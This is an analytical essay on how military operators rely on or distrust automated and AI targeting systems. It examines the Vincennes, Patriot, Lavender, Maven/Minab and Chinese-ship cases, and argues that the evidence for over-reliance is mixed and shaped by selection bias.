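The displays made it easier to mistake the airliner's climb for a descent. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, and the small consoles showed it as one number among many, so an operator had to compare readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. *Vincennes* had also changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, the number a nearby ship had given it. Another ship soon used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator who called up the old number would have seen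 the wrong aircraft, and one operator did call it up, for five seconds. But Crowe wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily explained the reports of a descent.

Crist thought the best explanation was stress, fatigue and the strain of combat. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who examined how the conditions might have affected the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a certain event reject data that do not fit. The conditions were stressful. A gun had jammed, and the ship heeled over in a hard turn at 30 knots. Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute once the aircraft came within ten miles. But the experts arrived after the hearings had closed and could not test their explanation against a calmer crew.

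Rogers's main adviser on air threats could have seen on his console that the aircraft was climbing, but he did not look. He trusted the colleagues who reported a descent, and later said, "I had no reason to doubt them." The case is therefore a poor example of automation bias, except perhaps for the single Mode II reading. It is not clearly algorithm aversion either, since nobody decided that the Aegis data were wrong.

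The crew of another US warship, the *Sides*, tracked the same aircraft but was not fighting gunboats. The ship's captain judged the aircraft harmless, and people in the control room shouted that it was a commercial flight. The comparison suggests that workload or expectation affected the *Vincennes* crew. But the airliner was not heading for the *Sides*, so that ship's captain had less to fear from waiting.

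The reviewers disagreed about what would have happened without the errors. Crowe thought that Rogers would probably have treated an unidentified aircraft much like an F-14, and that the altitude reports were unlikely to have determined his decision. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Defense Secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. These remedies address the operators and their interaction with the system, because its sensors had worked.

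### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw on their display what appeared to be such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the jet's transponder, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

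The machine misclassified the Tornado because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending jet could meet those criteria. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the jet's crew did not know about. A simpler, unencrypted query might have worked, but the battery did not have the codes. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

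The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They described the crew as fully trained, but found that the training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and that their battery had hit an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, a success that could have strengthened their trust in Patriot.

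Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the shootdowns as automation bias. For the Tornado, this is debatable, because the Patriot crew had little other information. They saw a symbol for an incoming missile and got no transponder reply, and much of the information that could have contradicted the symbol never reached them. They could have waited, but if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. The Army made the clearer error by teaching crews to trust a classifier whose criteria did not suit the war.

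Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how the F-18 came to be shot down. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Batteries could keep Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

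Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile for the interceptor's seeker to detect, and it detected the F-18 instead.

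According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The director misunderstood what his order would do, so he could have doubted the track and still caused the launch. His error therefore differs from that of a cadet who follows wrong advice about an aircraft. The commanders had added the standby step to guard against Patriot's mistakes, but it also made a new kind of human error possible.

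Hawley traces both shootdowns to decisions made over many years. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. After using that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, it came to trust Patriot too much, despite anecdotal reports of near misses. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. The general in charge of air-defence training later described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Low workload can therefore be as much of a problem as overload, because people find it hard to stay alert for an event that almost never happens.

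Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has an interest in an explanation that proves him right. But the British inquiry also blamed training that taught crews to trust the system.

### The Army's habits and the Navy's

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, use Patriot and Aegis to show how organisations shape reliance on automation. Both systems let people identify each track by hand or leave it to the computer, and authorise each shot or let the system fire by itself, but the Army and Navy used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and training consisted largely of rote drills. The Navy had several sailors help identify each track even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode, and warned them that its equipment could fail.

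The comparison shows that organisations with similar machines can develop different habits, but not how much those habits contributed to the accidents. Patriot crews expected ballistic missiles, which leave little time for human decisions, while *Vincennes* was fighting at sea near an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. The Navy training manual that CSET quotes also dates from 1991, three years after the crew of *Vincennes* made its mistake, so the Navy may have changed its training because of the accident.

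Preferring human judgement also does not necessarily make an operator cautious. Under the 1991 manual, sailors who receive no correct transponder reply and have little time must assume the aircraft is an enemy. A sailor who distrusts the equipment and follows this rule could fire just as quickly as a soldier who trusts a Patriot label.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claims about Lavender come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the investigation, officers mainly checked that the person was male. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats its findings that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the war, and that the system may have been wrong up to 10 percent of the time.

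The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that its analysts had to examine each target independently. The West Point paper also casts doubt on the claim that officers approved targets within seconds.

| Source | Main claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *+972 Magazine* | Some officers approved targets in about 20 seconds | Interviews with six officers, whom it did not name |
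| Israeli military | Analysts must check each target independently | Its own statement |
| West Point paper | Commanders' confidence levels explain the results better than hasty approval | One 2024 account, cited in a footnote |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The military described its rules, whereas the officers described what they did, and people can break rules or follow them carelessly. Confidence levels determine which people appear on the list, not how long an officer looks at each name, so a commander could have accepted a low level and an officer could also have checked each name in 20 seconds. Someone else might have checked the names for longer beforehand. Records of each approval could help settle the matter, but none of these accounts is based on them.

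If the figures are right, the check was weak. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name checks 180 an hour, and at an error rate of 10 percent, 18 of them would be wrong. Checking that each person is male would catch few of these errors, because any man whom Lavender wrongly links to Hamas would pass.

Trust, orders and workload may all have led officers to approve Lavender's targets quickly. One officer told *+972* that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. But officers also said that the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without requiring a thorough check of why it had selected those targets, and that superiors pressed them for more. An officer who distrusted Lavender might therefore have approved its targets just as quickly.

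Comparing approval times on quiet and busy days would help separate the effects of workload, trust and orders. If officers took much longer when few names were waiting, workload was probably part of the reason for the fast approvals. If they took 20 seconds even on quiet days, trust or orders would be more likely explanations. Comparing units with different rules could then help show how much the orders mattered.

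### Maven and the Minab school

The US campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how many strikes AI-assisted targeting can support. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Maven enabled US forces to strike 1,000 targets on the first day. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Gupta cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven suggested targets, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The head of US Central Command said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

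One of the strikes that day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Reuters reported that US investigators believed American forces were responsible. The *Post* reported that the school was on a US target list. A preliminary Pentagon review attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error about the location, and Keating writes that outdated data were the likely cause.

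Nobody has established that Maven nominated the school. A former senior defense official warned the *Post* against assuming so, because the site had probably been on US target lists for years. If people had put it there, the original mistake was theirs. Maven could still have contributed by passing on the old entry, giving it a high rank or helping planners to attack so many targets that nobody reviewed it properly. It could also have had no part in the strike. These possibilities require different remedies, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which occurred.

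Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Palantir had changed Maven so that it would review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. The change would help if old data were the problem, but it does not prove that Maven recommended the school. It could also make planners less inclined to check the data themselves. If the software caught 80 of every 100 outdated entries, and planners who had been catching half of them stopped checking, the number missed would fall from 50 to 20. If planners kept checking and caught half of the remaining 20, the number missed would fall to 10.

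The strike also shows why the information an approving officer sees matters. A photograph of a building and a precise set of coordinates can look convincing even if the building's use has changed. An officer with 10 minutes to examine them might do no better than one with 20 seconds unless the screen shows how old the intelligence is. It is unclear what the people who approved the Minab strike saw.

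### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship during the Iran war because an analyst using AI had wrongly stated in an intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. According to Keating, one of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war".

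Keating calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that CNN did not explain how the analyst had used AI. Only some of the possible explanations would be automation bias. The AI might have invented the cargo, and the analyst might have copied its claim without checking. The AI might also have accurately summarised a false document, or the analyst might have misread a correct answer.

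Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from. Her experience makes this plausible, but she was commenting on a press report and had not investigated the incident.

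The people who planned the boarding may not have known that AI was involved. They received a report from an analyst, and may have accepted claims they would have questioned from a chatbot because the report came from a person. In the Israeli experiments, personnel were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human analysts than from AI. If officers generally share that preference, false AI output could become more persuasive once an analyst has put it into a report. Marking which claims came from AI, and which documents support them, would let later readers check the claims themselves.

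Someone found the mistake in time, though the public account leaves out how. The method matters as much as the analyst's error, because it might show which safeguard worked. If another analyst caught the error in a routine check of the cargo, the armed forces could extend that practice, but a lucky catch would make the near miss more worrying.

Two days before CNN's report, witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warnings are expert opinion about a risk and do not show what happened at Minab or on the analyst's screen.

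### Why cases point towards over-reliance

These cases give mixed evidence that operators rely too much on machines, although people often cite them to support that claim. The experiments with targeting advice found more reluctance to rely on machines. In the table, the first three columns list established facts unless marked otherwise.

| Case | Human factors | Machine factors | Interaction factors | Unknown or disputed |
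|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Stress, expectation of an attack | Accurate sensors, no clear sign of climb or descent | Transponder query that needed moving by hand, spoken reports | Why the crew reported a descent |
| Tornado | Training to fire early and trust Patriot | Criteria that were too broad | Missing codes and communications | Whether the crew knew enough to hold fire |
| F-18 | Director's mistake about the mode | False track | Standby launchers in automatic mode | Whether the director did not know the mode or forgot it |
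| Lavender | Trust and pressure from superiors (alleged) | Error rate of up to 10% (alleged) | Very short checks (disputed) | How long officers usually took |
| Minab | Planners' knowledge (unknown) | Maven's part in the choice of target (unknown) | Outdated intelligence that nobody caught (probable) | Who or what nominated the school |
| Chinese ship | Analyst's checks (unknown) | AI's output (unknown) | False report that reached planners (reported) | How AI contributed to the error |

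The best evidence of over-reliance comes from the Patriot cases, although the F-18 was lost mainly because of confusion about the mode. The *Vincennes* crew neglected accurate data, and too little is known about Minab or the Chinese ship to classify either case.

The choice of cases also makes over-reliance look more common than it is. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, examines the downing of Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns, and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. In each case, someone fired at the wrong aircraft. Researchers who start from such accidents will find few operators who distrusted a correct warning and held their fire.

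Suppose operators make 100 serious errors in a year. In 25 cases they follow incorrect advice and strike the wrong target, and in 75 they reject correct advice and miss a real one. If investigators examine 20 of the mistaken strikes but only three of the missed targets, 20 of their 23 reports (87 percent) will concern over-reliance, even though it caused only a quarter of the errors.

Successful reliance also attracts little attention, because nobody opens an inquiry when nothing goes wrong. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can. Successful distrust becomes famous only in extraordinary cases, such as when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a computer's warning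 of American missiles to be false in 1983 and did not pass it on.

Armed forces could correct for some of this selection bias with data they already collect. Aegis recorded the position of Flight 655 and the operators' button presses second by second, so investigators could compare the recordings with the crew's testimony. Reviewers could do the same for a random sample of ordinary watches to find out how often crews ignored correct data or accepted wrong labels when nobody died.

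Feedback adds to the imbalance. A wrongful strike can leave bodies, wreckage and witnesses, but when an operator wrongly rejects a target, there may be nothing to connect that decision with a later attack. In an experiment, the researcher usually knows the right answer and can count both kinds of error. Operators in combat also learn from this uneven feedback. If a Patriot crew hits a missile, they see that the system worked, but they may hear nothing about the times the system nearly fired on a friendly aircraft.

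Approving more targets leads to more mistakes even if operators' behaviour stays the same. If one approved target in a hundred is wrong, a headquarters that approves ten a day makes a mistake about every ten days, while one that approves 1,000 a day makes ten mistakes a day. Operators also have less time to check each target unless more people do the checking. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day would take 167 hours of work, or seven people working around the clock.

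Combat also adds pressures that most experiments leave out. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate *Stark* in 1987, new rules emphasised that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Rogers therefore had reason to fear the consequences of holding fire.

Command pressure can also produce too little reliance. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction caused no deaths and there was no accident to investigate.
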